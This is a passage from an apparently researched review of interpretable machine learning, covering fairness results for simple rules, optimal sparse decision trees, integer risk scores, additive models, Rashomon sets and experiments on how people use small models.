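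The more inputs a model uses, the more likely it is that at least one will be missing. If each input is available 99.9% of the time and failures are independent, a model with 10 inputs will have all of them 99% of the time, but a model with 200 will have all of them only 82% of the time. Google suggests designing a system to give no prediction if an important input is unexpectedly missing. A developer could instead keep some redundant inputs as backups, but this helps only if the model has been trained to work without the missing one.

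Sculley and colleagues recommend running leave-one-input-out tests regularly and rewarding engineers for deleting inputs as much as for improving accuracy. They draw on professional experience and acknowledge that technical debt has no strict measure, so a developer cannot use their paper to determine how much accuracy an input must add to be worth its upkeep. Still, the paper suggests that ε should be larger than statistical uncertainty alone would justify.

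### When simplifying harms both accuracy and equity

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) prove in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* that, under certain conditions, a simple rule is both less accurate and less fair than an available alternative. People often assume instead that a simpler rule gives up some accuracy but is fairer, or at least easier to check for fairness.

In their model, an institution ranks applicants by a score and admits a fixed share of them from the top. Each applicant has a true value to the institution, such as the chance of graduating, and belongs to an advantaged or a disadvantaged group. Efficiency is the average value of those admitted, and equity is the share of them who come from the disadvantaged group. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

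- Group membership tells the institution nothing about an applicant's value once it knows all the other inputs.
- For any two combinations of inputs, the one with the higher value has a higher ratio of advantaged to disadvantaged applicants. This is the disadvantage condition.
- Every combination occurs in both groups, and no two sets of applicants have the same average value by coincidence, apart from people in the two groups whose inputs are identical.
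- A simple score sorts applicants into cells by fixing some inputs and ignoring others, and gives everyone in a cell that cell's true average. At least one cell mixes applicants of different value.

The last assumption covers both dropping inputs and small decision trees. The theorem is that for every simple score there is another score that is at least as efficient and equitable whatever share the institution admits, and strictly better on both for some share.

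Kleinberg and Mullainathan illustrate this with a college that stops reading essays. The version below uses invented numbers for 100 applicants from each group.

| | Advantaged | Disadvantaged | Chance of graduating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong grades and strong essay | 40 | 10 | 90% |
| Strong grades only | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| Strong essay only | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| Neither | 10 | 40 | 20% |

The ratio of advantaged to disadvantaged applicants falls from 4 in the top row to 0.25 in the bottom row, so the disadvantage condition holds. The round numbers produce a few coincidental ties, which tiny changes would remove. The college has 50 places and chooses at random among applicants with equal scores.

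| Rule | Average chance of graduating | Disadvantaged share of places |
|---|---|---|
| Grades only | 75% | 30% |
| Grades, with essays read only for disadvantaged applicants who have strong grades | 76.7% | 37.8% |
| Grades and group membership, ranked by average value | 77.1% | 0% |
| Grades and essays for everyone | 90% | 20% |

The second rule shows how the proof works. It separates the ten disadvantaged applicants who have both strengths from the large cell of applicants with strong grades, and admits them first. They are better than the cell's average and all come from the disadvantaged group, so admitting them first raises both measures. In other cases the proof instead moves advantaged applicants of below-average value down the ranking.

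The third rule illustrates a second theorem, which is that adding group membership to a simplified score will raise efficiency and lower equity. Among applicants with strong grades, the advantaged have a 77.1% average chance of graduating and the disadvantaged have a 70% chance, because more of the advantaged also have strong essays. A college that cares only about graduation therefore has a reason to discriminate once it stops reading essays, which it didn't have while it read them.

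In another hypothetical example from Kleinberg and Mullainathan, applicants are qualified if they have at least two of three strengths. Each strength occurs independently in 90% of the advantaged group and 10% of the disadvantaged group. The groups are of equal size, and the institution admits half of all applicants. If it uses only one input, 91% of those it admits will be qualified when that input is a strength, compared with 97.2% when it is group membership. A search for the best single input would therefore choose group membership, the only one of the four inputs that has no effect on whether an applicant is qualified. If three inputs were allowed, the search would choose the three strengths, and the institution would make no mistakes.

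Some evidence suggests that this effect occurs among human decision-makers. "Ban-the-box" laws stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite a large field experiment in which Agan and Starr found that racial disparities in callbacks increased significantly after such laws took effect. One of the main interpretations is that employers relied more on race when they could no longer see criminal records. The experiment studied people, not trained models, but the incentive is the same as in the college example.

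### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem does not imply that using more inputs makes a model fairer. In the college example, reading everyone's essay raises the average chance of graduating from 75% to 90%, but it cuts the disadvantaged share from 30% to 20%. The rule that improves both measures treats the two groups differently, which may be illegal if the groups are defined by race or sex. Kleinberg and Mullainathan reply that disadvantage can also be defined by geography or schooling, which admissions offices often consider. They also show that some simple scores can be improved only by treating applicants with identical inputs differently, for example by lottery, which a college might find hard to defend.

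The proof depends on the disadvantage condition, which requires more than a lower average. Kleinberg and Mullainathan construct a population in which the disadvantaged group has a lower average value, 0.174 against 0.182. Among applicants with the same first input, however, the disadvantaged ones have the higher average, whatever that input is. The flu table shows the same kind of reversal. Adding group membership to a score based on the first input then helps the disadvantaged group, and the result is a simple score that cannot be improved in both respects.

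Agarwal's *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Interpretability in Machine Learning* drops the disadvantage condition by measuring fairness differently. It counts a classifier's mistakes and gives those that hurt the disadvantaged group at least as much weight as the corresponding mistakes that hurt the advantaged group. On this measure a perfectly accurate classifier is also perfectly fair, which is not true when fairness is measured by the share of places. Every simplification that ignores group membership and mixes people with different chances of success can then be improved in both accuracy and fairness. The other main assumptions remain, including that group membership is uninformative once all the inputs are known. This is hard to satisfy with real data, because a dataset seldom records everything relevant.

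Neither proof covers linear models, so neither applies directly to a model produced by the lasso. Both also assume that the true averages are known. A developer has to estimate them from a limited sample, and a model with many more cells may overfit, so the developer may not be able to find a better complex rule even if one exists.

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, reach a related result without restricting the form of the model. They require only that its predictions are calibrated overall, so that, for example, 74% of the people with a prediction of 74% do repay. For a yes-or-no target they prove that

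total unfairness = mean squared error × (group A's share of those who repay − its share of those who do not)

The total has two parts, both weighted averages. Imbalance is the difference between the groups' predictions among people with the same outcome, and miscalibration is the difference between the groups' outcomes among people with the same prediction.

In the lending example, deleting the group input raises the mean squared error from 0.150 to 0.156 and total unfairness from 0.0469 to 0.0489. Imbalance falls from 0.0469 to 0.0169, as the developer wanted. But miscalibration rises from 0 to 0.0320, because people from A and B who live in the same area now get the same prediction, although 90% of one group and 70% of the other repay. Someone who cares mainly about imbalance could still reasonably prefer the deletion. Unfairness to one group can also cancel unfairness to the other in the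 total, so a low total does not prove that a model is fair.

These results concern what is possible in principle. Langlade and colleagues measured the range of models available in particular datasets. They limited a model's size and error, then searched for the models with the largest gaps between groups in each direction. Within 1% of the best training accuracy, they found models that strongly favoured a protected group and others that strongly disfavoured it. Tighter limits on size narrowed this range and sometimes harmed particular groups disproportionately. A developer with several lists of inputs within the error tolerance can therefore compare how each affects different groups before choosing. An extra input may be worth keeping for its effect on those groups, even if it adds almost nothing to accuracy.

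## How do you find the simplest model that is good enough?

Models with the same ten inputs can range from a score that fits on an index card to a decision tree with a thousand leaves. To follow Google's advice to use the simplest model that meets the performance goal, a developer needs a way to measure simplicity and a training method that controls it. Such methods exist for decision trees, point-based scores and generalized additive models, which add up one curve per input.

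### Measuring simplicity

The usual measure of a decision tree's complexity is its number of leaves. For a linear model, it is the number of nonzero weights. In a point-based score, where the weights are whole numbers, their size matters too, since most people can add 4 and −5 in their heads but would want paper for 417 and −538. For a model made of curves, developers count the curves and the interactions. Two inputs interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other, as with the two switches that control the staircase light.

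These counts cannot be converted into one another. Suppose a checklist gives one point for each of five symptoms and predicts illness at three points or more. It has only five weights, but the smallest tree that makes the same predictions has 20 leaves, because there are 20 different routes to a third "yes" or a third "no". A tree with only four leaves predicts the staircase light perfectly, but no score that adds up points for the two switches can do so.

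Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, conclude that nobody can consistently and objectively compare interpretability across different kinds of model. They use tree size and sparsity only as rough substitutes for interpretability. Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, likewise analyse complexity separately for each model family. So "the simplest model" has a clear meaning when a developer is choosing between two trees, but not when the choice is between a tree and a scoring system.

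### A price for each leaf

Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, train a tree to minimise

error on the training data + λ × number of leaves

where λ is the price of a leaf. At a price of 0.01, an extra leaf is worth having only if it corrects the predictions for more than 1% of cases. Here are three invented trees, with lower scores being better:

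| Leaves | Error | Score at λ = 0.01 | Score at λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% | 0.20 | 0.182 |
| 4 | 14% | 0.18 | 0.144 |
| 9 | 13% | 0.22 | 0.139 |

The 4-leaf tree is best at the higher penalty λ and the 9-leaf tree at the lower one. The 4-leaf tree is best for any λ between 0.002 and 0.02, so the developer doesn't have to set λ very precisely to get it.

Cross-validation can help choose λ, as it does for the lasso. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) compared five ways of tuning a tree's complexity on 109 datasets, including a penalty per leaf, a limit on depth and a limit on the number of splits. All five gave similar accuracy on new data, and all were better than no tuning.

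However, a penalty per leaf can miss the tree that a developer wants. Suppose there is also a 6-leaf tree with an error of 13.8%. It beats the 4-leaf tree only if λ is below 0.001 and the 9-leaf tree only if λ is above about 0.0027, so no value of λ selects it. A developer who wants an error of at most 13.9% would end up with nine leaves when six would be enough. Setting a hard limit on the number of leaves and raising it one leaf at a time avoids this problem and is closer to Google's literal advice.

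### Why greedy training falls short

The standard way to train a tree is still CART, which Leo Breiman and colleagues published in 1984. It starts with all the cases in one group and tries every possible split. It keeps the split that leaves the purest groups, does the same within each of them, and later prunes branches that contribute little. It usually measures purity by Gini impurity, the chance that two cases drawn at random from a group have different outcomes. CART is greedy, meaning that it never revises an earlier split.

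The staircase light shows how CART can miss the best tree. Suppose the light is on half the time, and a third input, a faulty sensor, agrees with it 60% of the time. The impurity starts at 0.5. Splitting on either switch leaves it at 0.5, while splitting on the sensor lowers it to 0.48, so CART chooses the sensor. If it stops there, it is wrong 40% of the time. If it continues, it has to split on both switches in each branch, which gives eight leaves. The best tree ignores the sensor and needs only four leaves to make no mistakes.

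Greedy training chooses one split at a time, and it needs a measure such as Gini impurity because a useful split may not improve accuracy. For example, a group of 80 people who repaid a loan and 20 who did not might be split into 50 who all repaid and a second group of 30 who repaid and 20 who did not. The majority in both groups repaid, so the tree still predicts repayment for everyone and makes 20 mistakes. The impurity, however, falls from 0.32 to 0.24 because the split has separated out 50 people who all repaid. A method that evaluates whole trees does not need this substitute for accuracy. Van der Linden and colleagues found that searching for the tree with the best Gini impurity gave significantly worse accuracy on new data than searching for the most accurate tree.

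On real data, the main drawback of greedy methods such as CART is that their trees are larger than they need to be. Van der Linden and colleagues report that CART without a depth limit was about as accurate as optimal trees of depth five, but produced trees five times larger. In an example from *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a review by Rudin and others, CART produced a 16-leaf tree for a small test problem, while the tree with the best balance of accuracy and size had nine leaves. Lin and colleagues point out that a developer using CART alone cannot tell how far a tree is from the best one.

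### Searching for the best tree

There are too many possible decision trees to check them all. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, cite a count of about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees of depth 4 for only 20 yes-or-no inputs. Hu, Rudin and Seltzer's *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2019) introduced the first method to find the best balance between accuracy and number of leaves in a practical amount of time. Lin and colleagues' GOSDT extended the method to other objectives and made it much faster.

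GOSDT saves work in two main ways. After a split divides people into two groups, it finds the best subtree for each group separately, because neither subtree depends on the other. It also stores each answer, so it solves the problem for each group only once, even if different sequences of splits produce that group. For example, splitting on age and then smoking produces the same group of older smokers as splitting on smoking and then age.

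The second way is to prove that whole groups of trees cannot beat the best one found so far. Suppose that tree scores 0.18, with a penalty of 0.01 per leaf. Any tree with 19 leaves would score at least 0.19 even if it made no mistakes, so the program can ignore all trees of that size or larger. It can also ignore every completion of a half-built tree if the finished leaves already misclassify 12% of cases and the completed tree would have at least seven leaves, because the score would again be at least 0.19. A leaf whose mistakes amount to less than 1% of the data never needs splitting, since the extra leaf would add more to the score than the split could remove. When the search finishes, no better tree exists for those data, that penalty and the splits that the developer allowed.

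GOSDT can also optimise measures other than plain error, such as balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on positive cases and the accuracy on negative ones. The fire alarm that never rings scores 99.9% on plain accuracy but only 50% on balanced accuracy, so it would no longer qualify as the simplest adequate tree.

Inputs with many possible values, such as income, remain difficult because each gap between two observed values is a possible split. Some earlier methods dropped splits between neighbouring cases with the same outcome, but Lin and colleagues constructed a dataset where this shortcut lowered the best achievable training accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%. McTavish and colleagues' *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) instead uses a black box, a large collection of trees, to narrow the search. The developer trains the collection first,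 then allows the single tree to split only where the collection did. The final tree makes its predictions without the black box.

More recent methods give up the proof of optimality to save time. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, noticed that good trees tend to make greedy choices near the leaves, but often not near the root. Their method, SPLIT, searches all combinations of the first few splits and judges each by completing the tree greedily. It then replaces the greedy parts with optimal subtrees. On bicycle rental data, SPLIT took about 10 seconds, compared with about 1,000 for GOSDT. A faster version, LicketySPLIT, looks only one split ahead at each step and usually took about a second.

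Looking one split ahead is enough for the staircase light. After a first split on one switch, the other switch predicts the light perfectly, and a greedy completion will find it. If there are three switches and the light is on when an odd number are up, no single switch helps even after the first split, so LicketySPLIT would miss the pattern. Such cases seem to be rare in practice. PRAXIS, the 2026 method of Heile and colleagues, also relies on approximate completions, yet on as many as 50 datasets its best tree always matched the score of a provably optimal one. On one dataset of news articles, it took less than three minutes, while the optimal method took more than 20 hours.

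### Point-based scores

A scoring system, or risk score, gives whole-number points for a few facts and converts the total into a risk. The sociologist Ernest Burgess proposed one for parole decisions in 1928, and doctors have used the Apgar score for newborns since the 1950s. Experts often chose the points by judgement or by rounding the weights of a statistical model.

*FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) presents two scores for the risk that a breast lesion is malignant. The paper's program learned both scores from the records of patients who had biopsies.

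| | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| Oval shape | −2 | no points |
| Irregular shape | 4 | 4 |
| Circumscribed (well-defined) margin | −5 | −5 |
| Spiculated (spiky) margin | 2 | 2 |
| Aged 45 or over | no points | 1 |
| Aged 60 or over | 3 | 3 |
| Total that means a 50% risk | 2 | 3 |

On score A, a 65-year-old with an irregular lesion and a circumscribed margin has 4 − 5 + 3 = 2 points, a risk of 50%. A 55-year-old with the same kind of lesion has −1 point, a risk of 28.6%. The conversion uses the formula

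risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−(total + w₀) / m))

where w₀ sets the total at which the risk is 50% and m sets how many points it takes to change the risk by a given amount. For score A, w₀ is −2 and the published risks imply that m is about 3.3. The user never sees this formula, only a table of totals and risks.

To learn the points, the program minimises the logistic loss

Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ × (totalᵢ + w₀) / m))

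where yᵢ is 1 for a malignant lesion and −1 for a benign one. This loss is large when the model is confident and wrong. The points must be whole numbers from −5 to 5, and at most k of them may differ from zero. The developer chooses k and can change the range of points.

Fitting a lasso and rounding the weights is quick but works badly. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the lasso weights are 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15, which round to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The first input no longer counts for more than the next two, and the fourth drops out. The lasso had also shrunk all the weights before they were rounded. Multiplying the weights by 3 before rounding gives 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 0, which keeps the proportions better, and the risk formula can divide by 3 to compensate. But the best multiplier varies from case to case, and rounding each weight separately ignores how the rounding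 errors combine.

RiskSLIM, which Ustun and Rudin describe in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016), searches the whole-number scores directly. It uses a cutting-plane algorithm, which replaces the curved loss with flat surfaces that touch it from below. The resulting problem is easier to solve, and each solution determines where to add the next surface. Since the surfaces never rise above the true loss, the program can always calculate a limit on how much better any other score could be than the best one found so far. Researchers have used RiskSLIM to build a screening questionnaire for adult ADHD and a score for seizure risk in intensive care.

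That guarantee takes time to compute. With a limit of 15 minutes, RiskSLIM did not finish on loan data from the credit-scoring company FICO for any score with more than one input. FasterRisk gives up the guarantee and works in three steps:

1. It adds inputs one at a time, like forward selection, but keeps the ten best partial models at each stage instead of one. At this point the weights need not be whole numbers.
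2. It swaps single inputs in the best model for others and keeps every version whose loss is at most 30% higher. The result is a pool of models that use different inputs.
3. For each model it tries about 20 multipliers and rounds the weights one by one, choosing each rounding to offset the errors from earlier ones.

Liu and colleagues prove a limit on how much loss the rounding can add, but not that the first step finds the best inputs. In their tests, FasterRisk's scores still ranked people by risk more accurately than RiskSLIM's, partly because the multipliers allow many more possible scores.

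### Generalized additive models

Score B gives no points for age up to 45, one point from 45 to 60, and four from 60. Plotted on a graph, this is a curve with two steps. A generalized additive model extends the idea to every input and lets the curves take any shape:

log-odds of the target = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_p(x_p)

The log-odds is a rescaled probability, b is a constant, and each f is a curve learned in training. To make a prediction, a person reads one height off each curve and adds the heights together. A linear model is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Rudin considers straight lines too crude for most medical and criminal-justice problems. For example, the risk that someone commits another crime falls with age and then levels off.

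An explainable boosting machine (EBM) builds such curves gradually. Suppose a model predicts how many days patients will stay in hospital, and partway through training it underestimates the stays of patients over 70 by two days on average. The training procedure fits a very small tree to the model's errors, using only age, and adds perhaps 1% of the result to the age curve, which raises the curve by 0.02 days for ages above 70. It then does the same for the next input, and cycles through all the inputs thousands of times. Because each tree uses a single input, the developer can add up all the trees for age and draw them as one curve.

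Because an EBM corrects its errors in small steps, using each input in turn, two nearly identical inputs end up sharing their effect, whereas the lasso might assign it all to one. Sharing makes the curves more stable, but each shows only about half of the combined effect, so a reader could wrongly conclude that neither input matters much. An EBM is also not sparse by default. With 200 inputs it can have 200 curves, and although each is readable, nobody could add them all up in their head. Billa and colleagues therefore class EBMs as decomposable and decision trees as simulatable, two of Lipton's three senses of transparency.

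A purely additive model cannot represent the staircase light. An EBM can include a limited number of interactions by adding terms that each depend on two inputs. A developer can draw each of these terms as a heat map. Interactions of three or more inputs are much harder to draw, so the method normally stops at pairs.

Other training methods keep the curves few and simple. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) shows an additive model for FICO's loan data with 11 inputs and no interactions. It took about three seconds to train and was right for 72% of applicants. A tree with seven leaves, which works only through interactions, was equally accurate. There is no objective way to decide which model is simpler. A loan officer who has to explain one refusal might prefer the tree, while an analyst who wants to see the effect of each input would probably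 choose the curves.

### Monotonic constraints

Google's coffee-shop rule is a monotonic constraint. It requires that a prediction never move in the wrong direction as one input changes and the others stay fixed. If two shops differ only in distance, the nearer one must rank at least as high. A farther shop can still rank higher if it has better reviews.

Such a rule is useful when the developer knows the direction of an effect but not its size. The rule fixes the direction, and the model learns the size from the data. This helps when data are sparse or misleading. For example, the only distant shops in a record of past visits may be famous ones that people crossed the city to reach. A model without the constraint could then learn that distance makes a shop more attractive.

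How to impose the constraint depends on the model. In a point-based score, the developer allows only zero or negative points for distance. FasterRisk can do this because it accepts a separate range of points for each input. In an additive model, the distance curve must never rise. Suppose its height is 2.0 for shops within one kilometre, 1.1 for shops one to two kilometres away, 1.4 for two to three kilometres, and 0.3 for shops farther away. The rise from 1.1 to 1.4 breaks the rule. If the two middle groups contain equally many shops, a standard repair is to give both the average, 1.25. A tree is harder to check because its splits on other inputs also matter. The developer has to find every pair of leaves that two shops differing only in distance could reach, and make sure that the nearer shop's leaf doesn't have the lower prediction.

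A fact about the world can be the wrong constraint for a particular model. Vaccination lowers the risk of flu, so a developer might require that it never raise the predicted risk. In the flu table, 10% of vaccinated people and 7.2% of unvaccinated people fell ill. A model with vaccination as its only input cannot fit those figures and obey the constraint, so its best prediction is 8.6% for everybody. The constraint prevents a misleading weight but makes the predictions worse. With age as a second input, the constraint does not reduce accuracy, because vaccinated people fell ill less often than unvaccinated people in both age groups. If a constraint that experts are sure of noticeably lowers accuracy, the developer should look for a missing confounder before dropping it.

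### Breiman's "Occam dilemma"

These methods find the simplest adequate model if there is one. In a 2001 essay, Breiman argued that there usually isn't, because accuracy and simplicity conflict. He called this conflict the Occam dilemma, after the principle of preferring simple explanations. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction, and preferred random forests, which combine many trees into a model that nobody can read.

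Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that Breiman judged simple models by poor examples. His simple models seem to have been straight-line models and CART trees, and a good tree may exist even when CART produces a weak one. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair, Isaac (now FICO), had raised a similar objection at the time. He found that scorecards with 27 to 36 inputs performed equally well on test data, and that his scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman dismissed this as an exception.

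The other part of the reply uses Breiman's own observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a killing. Rudin argues that if there are many good models, some of them are probably simple. Lesia Semenova, Rudin and others have made this argument mathematical, and Rudin and colleagues summarise it.

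Suppose a large class of complex models contains a smaller class of simple ones, and every complex model lies within a distance δ of some simple model, where distance measures how much two models' outputs differ. If the Rashomon set is big enough to contain a ball of radius δ, that ball contains a simple model, which is also a good model because it is in the Rashomon set. If the set has room for ten separate balls, it contains at least ten simple models. Similarly, if no point on a motorway is more than 5 km from a petrol station, any 10 km stretch includes a station, but a 1 km stretch may not.

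Semenova and colleagues' explanation of why the Rashomon set is often large begins with noise, meaning outcomes that the inputs do not fully determine. Two people with identical records may differ in whether they repay a loan. The explanation has four steps:

1. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample.
2. Performance on the training data therefore becomes a worse guide to performance on new data, and overfitting gets easier.
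3. The developer notices this in cross-validation and switches to a simpler class of models.
4. In the simpler class, a larger share of all the models come close to the best one.

Noise also directly narrows the gap between models' error rates. Suppose chance reverses the outcome for 30% of people, whatever their inputs. A complex model that captures the underlying pattern perfectly is still wrong about 30% of people. A simpler model that gets the pattern wrong for 5% of people is wrong about 32%, since 0.95 × 30% + 0.05 × 70% = 32%. The noise shrinks the gap between the two models from five percentage points to two, so a tolerance of three points would admit the simpler one.

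### Where the argument stops

The mathematical argument requires a large Rashomon set and simple models that can closely approximate the complex ones. Rudin and colleagues think the second condition is reasonable because small trees can approximate larger ones, and they suggest that a tree of depth about five is often enough for tabular data. But a tree of depth five can have 32 leaves. If a developer needs a tree with six, even the best one may not approximate the complex models closely enough for the argument to work.

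The first condition can fail when the inputs determine the outcome through a complicated rule. Rudin puts computer vision and language in this category, since a photograph fully determines whether it shows a chair. Complex neural networks do far better than simpler models on such problems. Problems with little noise can still have a large Rashomon set, however. If the classes are very distinct, as with the handwritten digits in a well-known test set, almost any kind of model does well.

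The same reasoning applies to post-hoc explanations that use a simple model to imitate a black box. The black box is a complicated rule without noise, because the same inputs always produce the same output. A simple model that imitates it will therefore usually lose some fidelity, even where an equally simple model trained on the real, noisy outcomes would predict them as well as the black box does. A developer who wants a readable model should generally train it on the outcomes.

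How noisy an outcome is also depends on the inputs. Whether a patient will return to hospital may look largely random given age and diagnosis, but much less so given scans and doctors' notes. The case for a simple model may therefore be strong for the columns already in a hospital's table but weaker for all the information the hospital could use. Noise also increases the simple model's own error, from 5% to 32% in the calculation above. With that much noise, no model of any complexity will meet a performance goal of 20% error.

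Rudin says that accuracy and simplicity do not conflict where outcomes are noisy. That is stronger than the mathematics supports, because the argument shows when a simple model must exist but not how often real datasets meet the conditions. Rudin also co-authored most of the methods described here, although van der Linden and colleagues, a separate group in Delft, agree that optimal trees achieve more with fewer leaves. A developer can test the claim on a particular dataset. Rudin and colleagues recommend first training several black boxes to see what accuracy is achievable, then trying to match it with modern interpretable methods, starting with a sparse additive model. The match is close enough if it falls within the tolerance ε.

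### Listing every good model

A training method normally returns one model. If hundreds of others are about as good, the developer may prefer to see them all. For trees, Arslan and colleagues' *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) defines the Rashomon set as every tree up to a given depth whose score, including the penalty for its leaves, is at most (1 + ε) times the best score. In the example above, the best score is 0.18. With ε at 3%, the limit is 0.1854, so the set includes another 4-leaf tree with an error of 14.5% but excludes the 2-leaf tree, whose score is 0.20.

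TreeFARMS, from 2022, was the first program to list such a set completely, but it often runs out of memory on larger problems. PRAXIS reduces the computation by estimating early whether a split can lead to a tree in the set. Suppose a tree's score, where lower is better, can be at most 0.1854, and quick approximate subtrees for the two sides of a split score 0.08 and 0.09. The total of 0.17 is under the limit, so PRAXIS keeps the split and sets the left side's limit to 0.1854 − 0.09 = 0.0954. If it later finds a right-hand subtree that scores only 0.085, it raises the left side's limit to 0.1004 and searches again. If the two estimates had added up to more than 0.1854, it would have dropped the split at once.

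This shortcut can miss a good tree when the quick estimate is too pessimistic, but it never includes a bad one. When Heile and colleagues compared PRAXIS with complete lists of the good trees, it found at least 98% of them on average for every dataset. For a dataset on customers leaving a phone company, with 472 yes-or-no inputs, PRAXIS took 35 seconds, while SORTeD took more than 34 hours. The developer still has to choose thresholds to turn numbers such as income into yes-or-no inputs. *ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents the first exact method that uses the order of the values directly, and finds that coarse thresholds can miss many good trees and some important inputs.

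An expert can use the list to apply requirements that would have been hard to write into the training objective. A program can select trees that obey a monotonic constraint, avoid an expensive medical test or have the smallest gap between groups. The interactive tool TimberTrek displays the 1,365 best small trees for the COMPAS data so that people can browse them by structure. Rudin and colleagues argue that having the list removes a bottleneck, because experts often recognise a flaw only when they see it, and without the list each objection would require retraining.

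As with choosing inputs, the developer needs fresh test data to measure the error of the chosen tree. People can also choose a tree for bad reasons. A lender could pick the tree that happens to look fairest on the measure a regulator checks, and an expert could pick one that confirms a mistaken belief.

The list also shows how much a person's prediction depends on the choice of model. Scores A and B for breast lesions are about equally good at ranking patients, and they give nearly the same risk to the 65-year-old with the irregular lesion. But for a 65-year-old with an oval lesion and neither kind of margin, score A gives a risk of 42.4% and score B gives 57.9%. A hospital that acts on risks above 50% would treat this patient differently depending on which score it used, even though their overall accuracy gives it hardly any reason to prefer one.

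## Do people understand and use small models better?

A score made of five whole numbers is easier to read than a neural network, but people who can read a model may not make better decisions with it. Experiments have measured three outcomes: whether people can predict the model's output, whether they rely on the model when it is more accurate than they are, and whether they notice its mistakes. People may do one of these without the others. For example, a loan officer could know which applicants a model will reject and still overrule it when it is right.

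### Pricing apartments with two inputs or eight

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) studied all three outcomes in four experiments with 3,800 participants. In the first, 1,250 people in the United States estimated the prices of apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side. The researchers recruited them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Everyone saw eight measurements of each apartment, such as its floor area, maintenance fee and distance from the subway.

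The researchers divided the participants at random into five groups of about 250. One group had no help. The other four had a linear model that used either two inputs or all eight, with its weights either visible or hidden. The two-input model was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

so an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet gets $1,015,000. The eight-input model had the same weights for bathrooms and floor area, and the researchers chose ordinary apartments for which the two models' predictions were the same to the nearest $100,000. The four groups therefore saw the same apartments and the same predictions, and differed only in how much they saw of the model.

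Participants first practised on ten apartments, learning the real price after each one. They then guessed what the model would predict for a new apartment, saw its prediction, and estimated the price themselves. The table shows the averages Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues report for ten ordinary apartments.

| Model | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Gap between own estimate and the model's | Error in own estimate |
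|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, weights visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight inputs, weights visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two inputs, weights hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight inputs, weights hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

Seeing a model's weights helped people predict its output only when the model had two inputs. People who saw the two-input model's weights made by far the most accurate predictions of the four groups, while those who saw the eight-input model's weights made the least accurate. Even the best group was off by $132,000 on average, although its members could have calculated the exact answer from the formula on the screen. Many of them presumably estimated instead.

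Being better at predicting the model's output did not lead to better use of it. Participants with the small, visible model followed its predictions no more closely than those with the large, hidden one. Following them more closely would have made their estimates more accurate, since both models' own errors on these ten apartments averaged about $180,000. Participants were still far more accurate with any of the models than with none. Accuracy differed little between the four presentations, by at most $16,000, or about 1% of the average price.

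A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten to resemble those in the rest of the country, gave much the same results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before seeing a model and then revised their estimates. This allowed the researchers to calculate the weight of advice:

|final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first guesses $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and changes their guess to $900,000 has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of 0.5. The average weight was 0.64 for the small, visible model and 0.60 for the large, hidden one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

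The researchers had planned that comparison in advance, but the paper's appendix reports less clear-cut results. With the two-input and eight-input models combined, people who could see the model's weights followed it slightly more closely in the third experiment and slightly less closely in the first. Seeing the weights may therefore affect how much people rely on a model, but not in a consistent direction.

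### Visible workings and unnoticed mistakes

The high value of a bathroom in the model makes its predictions badly wrong for unusual apartments. To test whether people would notice, the researchers added two such apartments at the end. One was a real apartment with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-input model predicted $1,190,000. The researchers invented the other, which had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. Both models predicted a price of about $1.5 million for it.

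In the first two experiments, people who could see the model's weights stayed closer to the inflated price of the invented apartment than people who could not. For the real apartment, the two groups stayed about equally close to the model's prediction, but those who saw the weights gave estimates further from the true price. People with no model estimated that apartment's price more accurately than people with one. The number of inputs had no strong effect on whether participants corrected these errors.

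Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. Another possible cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number one already has in mind. Participants who could predict the model's output well had just written down its inflated price as their guess. In the third experiment, participants first made their own estimates of every apartment, and seeing the weights no longer made them worse at correcting the model's mistakes.

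The fourth experiment tested the first explanation on 800 people, using only the two-input model. Participants no longer had to guess the model's prediction, which removed that source of anchoring. Half of them saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the weights estimated the price of the three-bathroom apartment at $1.43 million on average, compared with $1.32 million among those who didn't. With the warning, both groups averaged $1.27 million.

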